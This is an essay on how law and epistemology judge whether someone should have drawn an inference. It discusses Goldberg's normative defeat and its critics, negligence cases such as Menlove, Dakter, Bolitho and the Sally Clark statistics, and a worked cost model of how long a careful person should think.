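Goldberg's account differs most from the others when the reasoner lacks a relevant fact. Suppose the doctor had never learned that surgery makes clots more likely. He would have had less to infer from, so the first three accounts would be more lenient. Goldberg would still say that he should have known, because patients are entitled to expect doctors to have learned it. Goldberg accepts that a person can be someone who should have known even if their evidence at the time gave them no way of knowing. His account is therefore closer to the Restatement's "should know" than to its "reason to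 know".

According to a review of Goldberg's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts an expectation only if the practice behind it is established, has not been seriously challenged, and has widely acknowledged standards that tend to make people's beliefs more reliable. Goldberg also claims that epistemic standards exist because we are entitled to hold each other to them, rather than the other way round. The reviewer objects that he can't explain the standards this way while also requiring them to promote reliable belief, since that requirement is itself an epistemic standard.

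### Can unread evidence undermine a belief?

Goldberg also holds that evidence you should have had can take away your justification for a belief, even if you never see it, which is called normative defeat. In *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, Matheson sets out Goldberg's definition. It concerns cases where you believe something on evidence that supports it, but others are entitled to expect more of you, and meeting their expectations would have given you further evidence. If the combined evidence would not support the belief, your justification is already defeated.

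Goldberg describes a couple, Jackie and Jill, who keep a shopping list on the fridge. Jackie last looked at it three days ago, when it listed only apples. She goes to the shop without checking it again, believing that apples are all they need, and misses the note about milk. Goldberg judges that her behaviour was careless and that her belief was also unjustified. He defends normative defeat as the best explanation of such cases, but says in *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021) that he cannot claim to vindicate it there.

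Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, criticizes an earlier version of Goldberg's principle, on which a belief can be no more justified than it would have been had the person obtained the missing evidence. Suppose that a doctor's evidence makes a diagnosis 90% probable, and that an unread test result would lower this to 40% (both figures are invented). If justification is probability on the evidence, the principle limits her justification to 40% even before she reads the result. Reading it would then make no difference to how justified she is, although it should.

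Some of Benton's other objections concern the word "should". A teacher who slightly miscounts her class can still know that she has enough handouts, even if she should have known the right number. Someone who confidently asserts a falsehood should have known what they were talking about, yet there may have been no evidence for them to find. A professor who always returns her referee reports within a week creates an expectation that she will do so again, but she breaks no rule if the next one takes ten days. Goldberg distinguishes these predictive expectations from demands, but Benton asks what turns a social practice into a source of demands.

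Benton also suspects that the theory is circular. If you are in the pub with Blake and a friend texts you that Blake is in the park, you know that the text is mistaken. It doesn't undermine your belief that Blake is in the pub, and neither would leaving it unread. If you had only a note from Blake saying that he was going to the pub, the same text might well undermine your belief. Whether the missing evidence defeats your belief depends on whether you already know where Blake is, so defeat can't explain whether you know.

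The objection about probability seems the strongest, but it assumes that justification is support from the evidence a person has. Benton allows that Goldberg could give up that assumption. Justification would then mean something more like being entitled to rely on a belief, and a person can lose that entitlement without noticing.

Matheson defends evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. Jackie's belief fits her evidence, so it is justified. But it lacks what he calls robust justification, which also requires that the person gathered evidence responsibly. Separating justification from robust justification avoids some odd results of Goldberg's view. Suppose a lawyer, Lenny, believes his clients are liable, but would believe otherwise if he had read the law they expect him to know. The clients dismiss him, then change their minds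 before he hears of it. On Goldberg's view, Lenny's belief is unjustified at first, becomes justified when they dismiss him, and becomes unjustified again when they take him back.

Robust justification also covers negligence that does no damage. Matheson describes two economists, each asked whether a tax plan will pay for itself. Kat works on the question for a month, while Pat watches the World Cup and overhears Kat's correct conclusion in a bar. Pat now knows the answer, and more work would have turned up nothing against it, so there is no normative defeat, but she was still careless. Matheson's division seems more useful for deciding fault, because it lets us say that a person believed what their evidence supported and was negligent in having so little of it.

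### When expectations are too low

Simion, in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, another chapter of the same book, argues that social expectations are the wrong foundation. If social practices create the duty to take testimony seriously, then people in a society that has no practice of sharing information about sexual assault, or whose practice is to disbelieve victims, have no such duty towards victims. On that view, a society could weaken the evidence against sexual predators just by becoming more sexist. Goldberg could reply that disbelieving victims is unreliable. Simion answers that Goldberg's theory grounds reliability in what cooperation requires, and that a bad practice can be one that nobody could sensibly abandon.

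The Challenger case raises a milder version of this problem. If Diane Vaughan is right that people at NASA had come to see O-ring damage as normal, the managers' colleagues probably no longer expected them to be alarmed by it. It would be strange if that made the danger harder to infer. Goldberg can reply that the practice was unreliable, or that Boisjoly and others had seriously challenged it. Both replies seem fair, but the first relies on a standard of good reasoning that doesn't come from what people at NASA expected of each other.

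### Evidence never gathered and implications never drawn

Simion's other objection is that Goldberg's theory treats two kinds of failure as one. She imagines two detectives at a crime scene. Greg is lazy, glances round, finds nothing and concludes there is no evidence against the butler. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence, but because the butler is his friend, he doesn't believe that the butler did it. Both let down the people who rely on them, so on Goldberg's account each should have known. But Greg would have had to search properly to know, whereas Dave already had the evidence and only needed to accept it.

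Counting steps and Cherniak's account apply to Dave and not to Greg, because both start from what a person already believes. Simion's account also applies to Dave, but it goes a little further by including facts in plain view that a person has failed to notice. For her, a person is in a position to know a fact if their mind only has to take it in and process it. Greg was in a position to know about the knife if it was on the table in front of him, even if he never noticed it. If he had to open a drawer to find it, he could have come to know about it but was not yet in a position to know. Her category is therefore wider than "reason to know" in the Restatement, which starts from information the person has.

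Greg's failure falls under Goldberg's account, or under Matheson's requirement of responsible inquiry. Richard Feldman, another evidentialist, has argued that whether to gather more evidence is a prudential or moral question, not strictly an epistemic one. Simion thinks this argument can't be extended to cases like Dave's. She describes Mary, whose husband works late, comes home smelling of perfume and keeps having coffee with the same colleague. Mary is pleased that his career is going well and that he is making friends, and she never considers an affair. Her trust may be morally admirable, but she has still responded badly to her evidence.

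Feldman's point doesn't weaken a negligence claim against Greg, because the standard of care is a practical standard. But it changes what the claimant has to show. If Greg never asked about the man's legs, the claimant needs evidence of what doctors are expected to ask. If the man told Greg about the calf, the claimant needs evidence of what a doctor with a few minutes to think would have concluded from that.

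## How ordinary, expert and exceptional ability change what must be inferred

Some people can draw a conclusion that others with the same information would miss. English and American judges deal with this by holding all adults to a minimum standard, expecting more of people who know more, and comparing professionals with other members of their profession.

### Menlove's hayrick

The minimum comes from *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case about a man who claimed to have done his honest best. According to the edited report in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can ferment, heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned Menlove that this rick might do so. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said he would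 chance it. He made a sort of chimney through the hay instead. The rick caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney, and the flames spread through his barn and stables and destroyed the cottages.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

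Chief Justice Tindal refused to let the standard follow each person's own judgment. Judgment varies as much as the length of people's feet, he said, so such a standard would be no rule at all. Juries had long managed to apply the prudent-man test to people who looked after other people's goods.

Tindal's point about uncertainty is not very convincing, since juries often have to decide whether someone acted honestly. The case is also a poor test of the rule it is famous for, because Menlove did not have to work out for himself that the hay might catch fire. Other people had told him. A jury might well have found against him even under his own lawyers' test, on the ground that he was taking a chance with someone else's cottages. But Tindal's rule also covers a man who gets no warning and is honestly too slow to see the danger.

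### Children and people with disabilities

This minimum has exceptions. English and American courts compare a child with a careful child of the same age, and American courts usually allow for the child's intelligence and experience as well. Courts also allow for physical disability but expect the disabled person to compensate for it.

In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania denied damages to a nearly blind salesman who had fallen into a trench seven or eight feet deep in a Philadelphia pavement. The court faulted him for walking without a cane, a guide dog or a companion, since he knew he could not see and everyone knows that city pavements sometimes have holes. It did not blame him for failing to see the trench. In *Davis v. Feinstein* (1952), a blind man fell into an open cellarway while tapping the ground ahead with his cane. The same court refused to treat him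 as careless just because the cane had missed the opening.

Blindness therefore excused these men from seeing the hole, but not from inferring what a blind person needs to do to stay safe. One might likewise expect people who reason badly to allow for their poor judgment. Someone who knows they are a poor judge of hay can ask a better one, and Menlove got good advice without asking. But a blind man generally knows that he is blind, while noticing that one's own judgment is poor takes some judgment.

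### Is the minimum unfair?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, defended the minimum in *The Common Law* (1881). He imagined a man who is born hasty and awkward and is always having accidents. Holmes wrote that the courts of heaven will no doubt allow for the man's defects, but that he is as much trouble to his neighbours as if he were careless on purpose. Holmes added that courts cannot measure a person's powers accurately, and that people who live together have to be able to count on a certain average of conduct. He accepted that the burden falls unevenly, because an intelligent and prudent person has to pay only after failing to use foresight they have, while someone below the average can do everything in their power and still have to pay.

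Holmes thought that severe insanity should be an excuse, but American courts have mostly made no allowance for an adult's mental disability.

It seems wrong to blame someone for missing an inference they could not have drawn, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to punishing people who lacked the capacity to take care. Making them pay compensation is easier to justify, because somebody has to bear the cost of the cottages and Vaughan had done nothing except own them. But the same argument would make a careful man pay if his rick caught fire despite every precaution, and negligence law doesn't go that far. The minimum standard is therefore a compromise in which people pay for the results of below-average judgment but not for bad luck. As a result, courts find some people negligent who were merely slow-witted.

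### Ability above the minimum

Under section 289(a) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person must recognise any risk that someone with a reasonable person's attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment would notice. Clause (b) adds that a person who has more of any of these qualities must use the extra too. This is called the superior knowledge rule, although it covers all six qualities.

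The official explanation in comment m, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted in *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* (2015), is that the ordinary levels are only a minimum. A person who exceeds them must use their superior qualities "in a manner reasonable under the circumstances". The standard becomes that of a reasonable person with those qualities.

The American Law Institute restated the rule in section 12 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010. (Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) is a different provision, which defines "reason to know".) Under the new section, having more skill or knowledge than most people is one of the circumstances to consider in deciding whether an actor was reasonably careful. The section does not mention intelligence. Under its official comment, extra skill does not create a standard higher than reasonable care, which is hard to reconcile with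 comment m, where the standard "becomes" that of a more able person.

### *Osborne* and *Dakter*

In *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931), the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted the superior knowledge rule although the case did not require it. A 13-year-old newspaper errand boy was cycling back to work when a motorist opened a car door into him and dislocated his elbow. The court rewrote the general instruction on negligence and added that someone with superior perception or knowledge must "exercise his superior powers" in judging whether their conduct is too risky. The judges did not suggest that the motorist had such powers. Only the boy's standard differed from an ordinary adult's, because the trial judge had told the jury to compare him with boys of his own age, intelligence and experience.

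*Dakter* involved an expert driver, Dale Cavallino, who had been driving semi-trucks for 31 years. In May 2008, in Elroy, Ronald Dakter turned left across the path of Cavallino's 65-foot truck, and the collision seriously injured Dakter. The trial judge told the jury that Cavallino had a duty to use the care, skill and judgment of a reasonable semi-truck driver, given what licensed drivers know. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter, and assessed Dakter's damages at about $1.1 million.

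Training can change what a person should infer. Cavallino's trailer was empty and the road was wet. A retired truck-driving instructor testified that an empty trailer takes longer to stop and that, according to the textbooks, truckers should cut their speed by a third on wet pavement. An ordinary motorist might well guess that an empty trailer stops sooner because it is lighter. A trained driver should conclude from the rain and the empty trailer that he needs to slow down well before the junction.

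Cavallino argued that all road users owe the same care and that the instruction had held him to a higher standard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, relying on two rules. Under the superior knowledge rule, people must use the special knowledge and skill they actually have. Under what the court called the profession or trade principle, people doing skilled work must use the knowledge and skill that a reasonable member of their occupation would use. The two can apply together, so a doctor who knows more than most doctors must use the extra knowledge. The court held that neither rule raises the standard, which is always ordinary care. Quoting a leading textbook, it said that a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses his special knowledge, but not that he owes a higher standard of care.

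Three justices had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack thought the instruction plainly set a separate standard for truck drivers, and that this was wrong because truckers and other motorists share the road. She voted to uphold the verdict only because she thought the mistake made no difference. Justice Ziegler, joined by Justice Gableman, accepted the instruction but pointed out that it would have been wrong if Cavallino had been driving a car.

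In *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, an article for defence lawyers, Hackett thinks that the rule raises the standard in practice. He also accuses the 2015 court of quoting the 1931 *Osborne* opinion selectively, because it left out the words that follow the passage about superior powers, "so the instruction would not be applicable to such a case". He thinks these words show that the earlier judges believed more able people should be held to a higher standard.

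The omission matters, but the missing words are ambiguous. The 1931 instruction required jurors to assume the knowledge of "an ordinarily reasonable person". That would be wrong for anyone who knew more, so the instruction would need changing whether or not the standard rose. However, the sentence just before it exempted children from the instruction, and they do have a different standard.

### Knowledge and intelligence

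The court's distinction works well for knowledge of particular facts. Suppose two warehouse managers store the same chemicals, and one has received a notice that the drums leak. We can ask what any careful person would do after reading the notice, without claiming that its recipient owes more care than the other manager.

Now suppose that neither manager has a notice, but both have read the same safety sheets, from which one can work out in six steps that two of the chemicals will produce a poisonous gas if they mix. Suppose also that an ordinary careful manager would get through three of the steps. One of these managers is ordinary, and the other is exceptionally quick and would get through all six in a minute. Under section 289, the quick manager should have separated the drums, but the ordinary one did not have to, even though they had the same information.

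One could still say that both managers owe the same thing, namely reasonable use of whatever ability they have. But that is very close to the standard Menlove asked for, and the court refused it. If intelligence is just another circumstance, it ought to count when a person has too little of it, but, as with "reason to know", it counts only when they have more than most. (Ignorance of things everyone knows is no excuse either, so the same difficulty affects general knowledge to some extent.)

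A fairer version of the court's point is that intelligence changes which risks a person should recognise, but not what they must do about a risk once they recognise it. If both managers realised that the drums were dangerous, both would have to take the same precautions. On this reading, it makes sense to tell jurors that the standard is still reasonable care, and doing so may stop them from demanding perfection of anyone clever. But in a case about a missed inference, the question is which risks the person should have recognised. Comment m seems more accurate than the *Dakter* opinion on that question, because the standard does rise with intelligence.

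Less authority supports this for intelligence than the Restatement (Second) suggests. *Osborne* mentions superior perception and knowledge, but not intelligence. One textbook quoted in *Dakter* mentions superior intelligence, but its examples are experienced milk haulers, hockey coaches, expert skiers, construction inspectors and doctors, who all have training or experience and are not merely clever. Justice Ziegler wrote separately partly to say that such passages do not state Wisconsin law.

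Courts have practical reasons for caution here. A driving licence or a training record can show what someone knew, but it is much harder to prove that a person was clever enough to make a particular inference at a particular time. Even people who solve hard problems at work make simple mistakes at home. Much of what looks like exceptional reasoning in experts is also knowledge. A truck driver, for example, doesn't have to work out his stopping distance on a wet road from physics, because someone taught him the rule.

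### Following one's profession

The leading English case on professionals is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Doctors disagreed about relaxants, which reduced the risk of fractures but carried a small risk of death. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. He also said that a professional needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, not the highest. The jury found for the hospital.

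This helps a doctor who knows less than the best doctors, but it doesn't settle what happens to a doctor who knows more and fails to use that knowledge. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a case about a worker who died of cancer caused by mineral oil, Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. So English law has something like the superior knowledge rule, at least for employers.

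A more obvious worry about *Bolam* is that professionals could excuse each other's bad reasoning. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, dealt with this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. A nurse twice called a senior doctor, who did not come. His breathing later failed, and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come. Only a tube in his airway would have saved him, however, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The claim therefore depended on whether failing to insert a tube would have been negligent, and the medical experts disagreed about that.

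Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge need not accept a body of professional opinion just because experts sincerely hold it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. A judge may reject an opinion that can't withstand logical analysis, although Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected this to be rare. In *Bolitho*, the judges accepted the defence experts' view because the tube carried risks of its own and the boy had seemed well between attacks, so the claim failed.

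An American federal appeals court had already gone further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither captain heard the storm forecasts. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. What most people in a trade do is usually good evidence of what is reasonable, but it doesn't decide the question. (In American malpractice cases, courts have usually given medical custom more weight than this.)

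The captains lacked a forecast, so their case is closer to a failure to inquire than to a missed inference. But a trade can lag in its methods of reasoning as well as in its equipment. Leaving the undamaged flights out of the comparison would have been a careless way to look for a pattern even if every rocket engineer in 1986 had done it.

### One in 73 million

In November 1999 Sally Clark, an English solicitor, stood trial for murdering her two infant sons. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified for the prosecution that in a family like hers the chance of two cot deaths, meaning sudden infant deaths with no explanation, was about 1 in 73 million. A study had estimated the chance of one such death in a comparable family at 1 in 8,543. Squaring this gives

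1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849.

The chance of two events is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first).

Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that the first makes the second no more or less likely. Brothers share many genes and usually a home, and something in either might contribute to both deaths. *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, a study of how people understand joint probabilities, uses an estimate that a second cot death is 4.3 times as likely after a first. On that estimate, the chance of two cot deaths is about 1 in 17 million.

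That is still tiny, and the study notes that assuming independence can't have been the only mistake. The figure is an estimate of how often two cot deaths happen in families like this one, not of how likely Clark was to be innocent. Her chance of innocence also depends on how rare the alternative explanation is, because two infants in this family had already died. Suppose that the mother murders two infants in 1 in 50 million such families (an invented figure), and that murder and cot death are the only possible explanations. Then cot death would be about three times as likely as murder before considering any other evidence. Treating the 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

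The jury convicted her, but judges quashed her convictions at her second appeal in January 2003 because the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed relevant evidence, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006). The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal because of the statistics too, if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

### The disciplinary rulings

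Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 its panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his removal from the medical register. In February 2006 Mr Justice Collins reversed this, holding that Meadow's conduct was not serious professional misconduct and that experts who testify honestly should normally be immune from disciplinary proceedings over their evidence. That October, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006), the Court of Appeal rejected the immunity but agreed, by two judges to one, that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct.

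Peacock and Foster (2006) report in *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow* that the panel had accepted that Meadow acted in good faith and made a mistake that people make easily and often. Peacock concludes that there is no such thing as "no-fault misconduct". That may be right about misconduct, but good faith doesn't show that there was no fault. Menlove may have acted in good faith too, and the case of the tugs shows that a mistake everyone makes can still be careless.

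The rulings therefore don't settle whether Meadow was negligent. Serious professional misconduct is a more serious charge than negligence, and fitness-to-practise proceedings exist to protect the public from unfit doctors, not to punish past mistakes. Clark could not have tested the question by suing him either, because witnesses were immune from civil claims over their evidence in court.

### How much statistics should a paediatrician know?

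The fact that many people make Meadow's mistake suggests that some competent paediatricians would have made it. If that were enough to show that a responsible body of doctors accepted his reasoning, the *Bolam* test would protect him. But *Bolitho* would allow a judge to ask whether the reasoning withstands logical analysis, and squaring the figure without a good reason to think the deaths independent does not. (This only applies the tests by analogy, since both concern claims for negligence.)

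Noticing the independence mistake also seems to take little statistical skill. The arithmetic is simple, and the main question is whether something that contributes to cot death might run in families or persist in a home. A paediatrician is better placed to ask that than most statisticians. Meadow took the figure of 1 in 73 million from a study that included a warning that the figure left out other factors that might run in families. So noticing the mistake seems to have been within reach of an ordinary paediatrician who had time to prepare, and more clearly within reach of one who specialised in infant deaths.

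Comparing the chances of murder and cot death is harder. Doctors make similar comparisons when they weigh a rare disease against a common one, but here the figures were uncertain and lawyers were asking the questions. The Royal Statistical Society and the paediatricians' college later studied an imaginary case in which a baby had a nosebleed and a life-threatening collapse, and a sibling had already died a cot death. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* reports that the two bodies systematically reviewed the research and found much more uncertainty about whether this indicated abuse than expert advice had suggested. It would be unreasonable to expect a paediatrician to do that work alone.

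Meadow could have told the court that he was not a statistician. According to a summary of the February 2006 judgment on Casemine's *Meadow v. General Medical Council* page, Mr Justice Collins thought that Meadow should have disclosed this, but that the failure was not serious misconduct. He also thought that Meadow's eminence placed no greater burden on him than on any other expert witness. That seems right if eminence means reputation, but under the American rule any extra knowledge of infant deaths behind that reputation would count. Meadow did not have to be able to do the calculation correctly to see that somebody else should check it. Knowing the limits of one's expertise is a much more modest requirement than knowing statistics, and it resembles what the Pennsylvania judges expected of the blind salesman.

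## How much thinking reasonable care requires

Thinking takes time, and nobody can think through everything that might go wrong. So someone who missed an inference may have stopped thinking at a sensible point. American judges sometimes use a formula to decide whether a precaution such as a lock or a watchman was worth its cost, and economists have applied the same reasoning to attention and thought.

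### The Hand formula

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced it near the bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the bargee who looked after it had gone ashore the previous evening. It sank with its cargo of flour. The judges had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault because the bargee was away.

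Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the opinion about the tugs without radios, said that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

(Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, which reprints the opinion, has the sign the wrong way round, although the words before it are correct.)

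Hand applied his formula without numbers. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that a bargee can't be expected to stay aboard all the time. This bargee had been away for 21 hours, in a busy wartime harbour, and had made up a story to explain his absence. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The missing precaution was someone's attention. The bargee could not have stopped the propeller from making the hole, but had he been aboard, he would have gone below, seen the damage and called for help.

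Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists nearly the same primary factors for deciding whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. As Zipursky (2009) notes, the word "foreseeable" occurs twice. This matters for missed inferences because foreseeing a danger can take work, and section 3 doesn't specify how much of it a careful person must do.

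Courts rarely do arithmetic when they apply the formula. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), an intruder attacked a hotel guest after getting in through an unlocked sliding door. She argued that the hotel should have had better locks and more guards, but didn't tell the jury what these would cost, and the jury found for the hotel. Judge Richard Posner, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, upheld the verdict. He thought the formula was the most precise statement of the negligence test, but conceded that jurors would be "intuiting rather than measuring" its terms for many years to come.

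### One more step of care

The formula is easy to misapply when people can take more or less of a precaution. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost 100. Without care, its probability is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%.

A reasonable person stops at moderate care, because going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and saves only 2. High care is still better than doing nothing, since it costs 6 and saves 7, but most of that saving comes from moderate care. With moderate care, accidents will still happen 10% of the time, and their victims will have no claim in negligence.

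How much a person thinks is also a matter of degree, so the right comparison is between the burden of another minute's thought and the harm it is likely to prevent.

### Thought as a precaution

Posner counts the burden of learning about a risk as part of B. In one of his examples, a 1935 New York case, a trespasser sheltering in an unfinished house died because a contractor had connected a gas main to the water pipes. New houses are normally safe, so finding out about the gas would have taken the trespasser far more effort than seemed worthwhile. Posner uses this to explain why the court did not let the builder rely on the usual rule that protects owners against trespassers.

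The choice of negligence rule also affects how much people find out about risk. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared several such rules. Rules that require people to gather as much information as is worth gathering lead them to do so and to take the right amount of care. Other rules can lead them to gather too much information or too little.

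Computer scientists have a similar idea called the value of computation, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990 for programs that have to decide how long to search before acting. It is

expected value of the action chosen after the computation − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of the time.

A computation is worth making only if it might change what you do and the likely improvement outweighs what is lost by delaying.

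### A stopping rule

This example uses invented numbers. A builder is about to knock down an inside wall. She has the drawings and has looked round the house, and by putting the two together she can work out whether the wall holds up the floor above. The chance that it does is p = 0.02. If it does and she misses the danger, the loss is L = $100,000. If she sees the danger, she can avoid the loss by putting in supports for B = $500. Each minute of thought costs c = $2.

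Suppose that after t minutes she has a chance 1 − e^(−t/τ) of seeing the danger if it is there, with τ = 10 minutes. In other words, she would spot 63% of such dangers in the first ten minutes, 63% of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. The chance that she misses a danger that is there is e^(−t/τ). Ignoring false alarms, the average total cost is

ct + pB(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + pLe^(−t/τ) = ct + pB + p(L − B)e^(−t/τ).

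Thinking for slightly longer costs c per minute and reduces the last term at a rate of p(L − B)e^(−t/τ)/τ per minute. She should stop when these are equal, which gives

t* = τ ln[p(L − B)/(cτ)].

At that point her chance of missing a danger that is there is cτ/[p(L − B)]. With these numbers, t* = 10 × ln(1,990/20), or about 46 minutes, and the tolerated chance of a miss is about 1%. (The calculation charges her for all 46 minutes even if she spots the danger early. Letting her stop when she finds it changes t* by only about twelve seconds.)

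| Minutes of thought | Chance of missing a danger that is there | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 10 | 37% | $762 |
| 20 | 14% | $319 |
| 30 | 5% | $169 |
| 46 | 1% | $122 |
| 60 | 0.2% | $135 |
| 90 | 0.01% | $190 |

Giving up after ten minutes would be negligent, because it saves $72 of her time but adds about $712 to the average loss from accidents. If she thinks competently for 46 minutes and the floor still collapses, she is not negligent under this rule, even though she could have reached the right conclusion.

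She could also put supports under every ceiling without thinking first, at $500 per ceiling. That is better than neither thinking nor adding supports, but worse than thinking first. If the supports cost only $100, she should put them in without thinking first. The managers on the Challenger teleconference had a similar precaution available, since they could wait for a warmer day without working out how the joint would fail.

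Multiplying the 2% by the 1% gives an overall chance of harm of about 1 in 5,000. The formula for this chance is cτ/(L − B), which does not depend on p. So a more dangerous job calls for more thought, but the builder can stop at the same remaining risk. If the risk starts below 1 in 5,000, she need not think about it at all.

A quicker thinker can stop sooner but must leave a smaller chance of a miss. If the builder were twice as quick, with τ = 5 minutes, she could stop after about 26 minutes, but the tolerated chance of a miss would fall to half a percent. This fits the rule in section 289 of the Restatement (Second) that people with extra ability must use it. A machine's c and τ may both be tiny, which would change the answer much more.

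Time spent thinking can also harm other people. Perry (2024) imagines a bus that could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of risk. But if the passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital, the delay also deprives patients of care worth $480, so slowing down costs $530, more than the risk it prevents. Similarly, a doctor who spends an extra 46 minutes on one patient keeps the others waiting, and c should include any harm the wait does them.

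### Dangers nobody has thought of

To use the rule, the builder needs a value for p before she starts thinking, but she may have to think to find out how dangerous the job is. A rough guess is often good enough. If she guesses p ten times too low, she stops after 23 minutes and the average cost rises from $122 to $256. If she guesses ten times too high, she thinks for 69 minutes and the average cost is $150. So in this example, someone who is unsure of p should lean towards thinking longer.

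Steven Sullivan makes a more basic objection to the economic approach in his essay *Or Should Have Known*. Posner writes that people "cannot weigh costs that are unforeseeable", but also asks whether they had reason to foresee them. Sullivan replies that people can attach a cost to a danger only if they have already foreseen it, so their calculations give them no reason to look for a danger that has never occurred to them. He calls not knowing what one doesn't know "sheer ignorance", a term he borrows from the economist Israel Kirzner.

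This counts against the view that people always calculate whether each danger is worth investigating. But a person can estimate the chance that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. A builder who remembers that about one job in fifty had a serious problem he hadn't foreseen can put the chance at 2% for the next job. This reply requires relevant experience, which the water company in *Blyth* lacked.

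Lawyers often avoid estimating p by asking whether something should have prompted the person to think. Posner and William Landes discuss the traditional rule that a dog's owner is liable only if the owner had reason to suspect that the dog was vicious, usually because it had already bitten someone. Until there is such a reason, the owner need not consider whether the dog is vicious. The rule is crude, but an owner can apply it.

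Another doubtful assumption is that each extra minute of thought is equally likely to reveal a danger that is still hidden. Some people will never see a particular danger however long they study the drawings, and more thought only gives them time to find meaningless patterns. If the builder has made no progress after half an hour, asking an engineer may be a more careful use of the next ten minutes.

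### Deciding how long to think

Working out t* also takes thought. If the builder has to decide how long to think, she presumably has to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. If a rule required her to optimise at every level, she could never begin.

In practice she can stop the regress early and settle for about three quarters of an hour, because there is little to gain from getting the answer exactly right. Anywhere between 40 and 55 minutes, the average cost is within about $6 of the minimum. Once she knows she is in that range, three minutes spent refining the figure would use up everything she could hope to gain.

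But this only works once she has a rough range. Russell and Wefald dealt with the problem by having programs estimate the value of one computation at a time, as if they would act immediately afterwards. This method takes little computation, but it can undervalue a step that is useful only in combination with another. A doctor might see no point in asking about a patient's leg or looking up an old operation, because neither a sore calf nor the operation alone would change the treatment. Both facts together might lead him to order a scan.

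The regress is less serious for the law because a jury can ask whether the builder thought for roughly as long as the job required, without knowing how she chose her stopping point. Professions also settle much of the question in advance by teaching people which signs mean they should pause to think.

### Emergencies

Delay is more dangerous in an emergency, and there may be no time to think. If the ceiling is already creaking and the builder has only five minutes, she has a 39% chance of working out why. If each minute of delay adds $200 in expected harm, cτ exceeds p(L − B), and she should get everyone out without trying to work out the cause.

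Under the American emergency doctrine, juries may excuse mistakes made in an emergency, even if they would otherwise be clear negligence. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, describes the doctrine as covering emergencies that the claimant or another defendant created. In a related New York case from 1941, a driver pulled the emergency brake and jumped out of his car to escape a gunman. The car injured people on the pavement, but he was not liable. The excuse is much less convincing when the person caused the emergency by failing to think earlier, when they had time.

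### Habits, checklists and lapses

Many dangers recur so often that it would be wasteful to reason about them from scratch each time. Suppose that 1,000 builders have identical walls, and that either all the walls hide the same danger or none do. If each builder thinks for 46 minutes, they spend about 767 hours in total. One person thinking for all of them should take longer than 46 minutes, about 115, because missing the danger would do a thousand times as much harm. That person can then give the others a line on a checklist.

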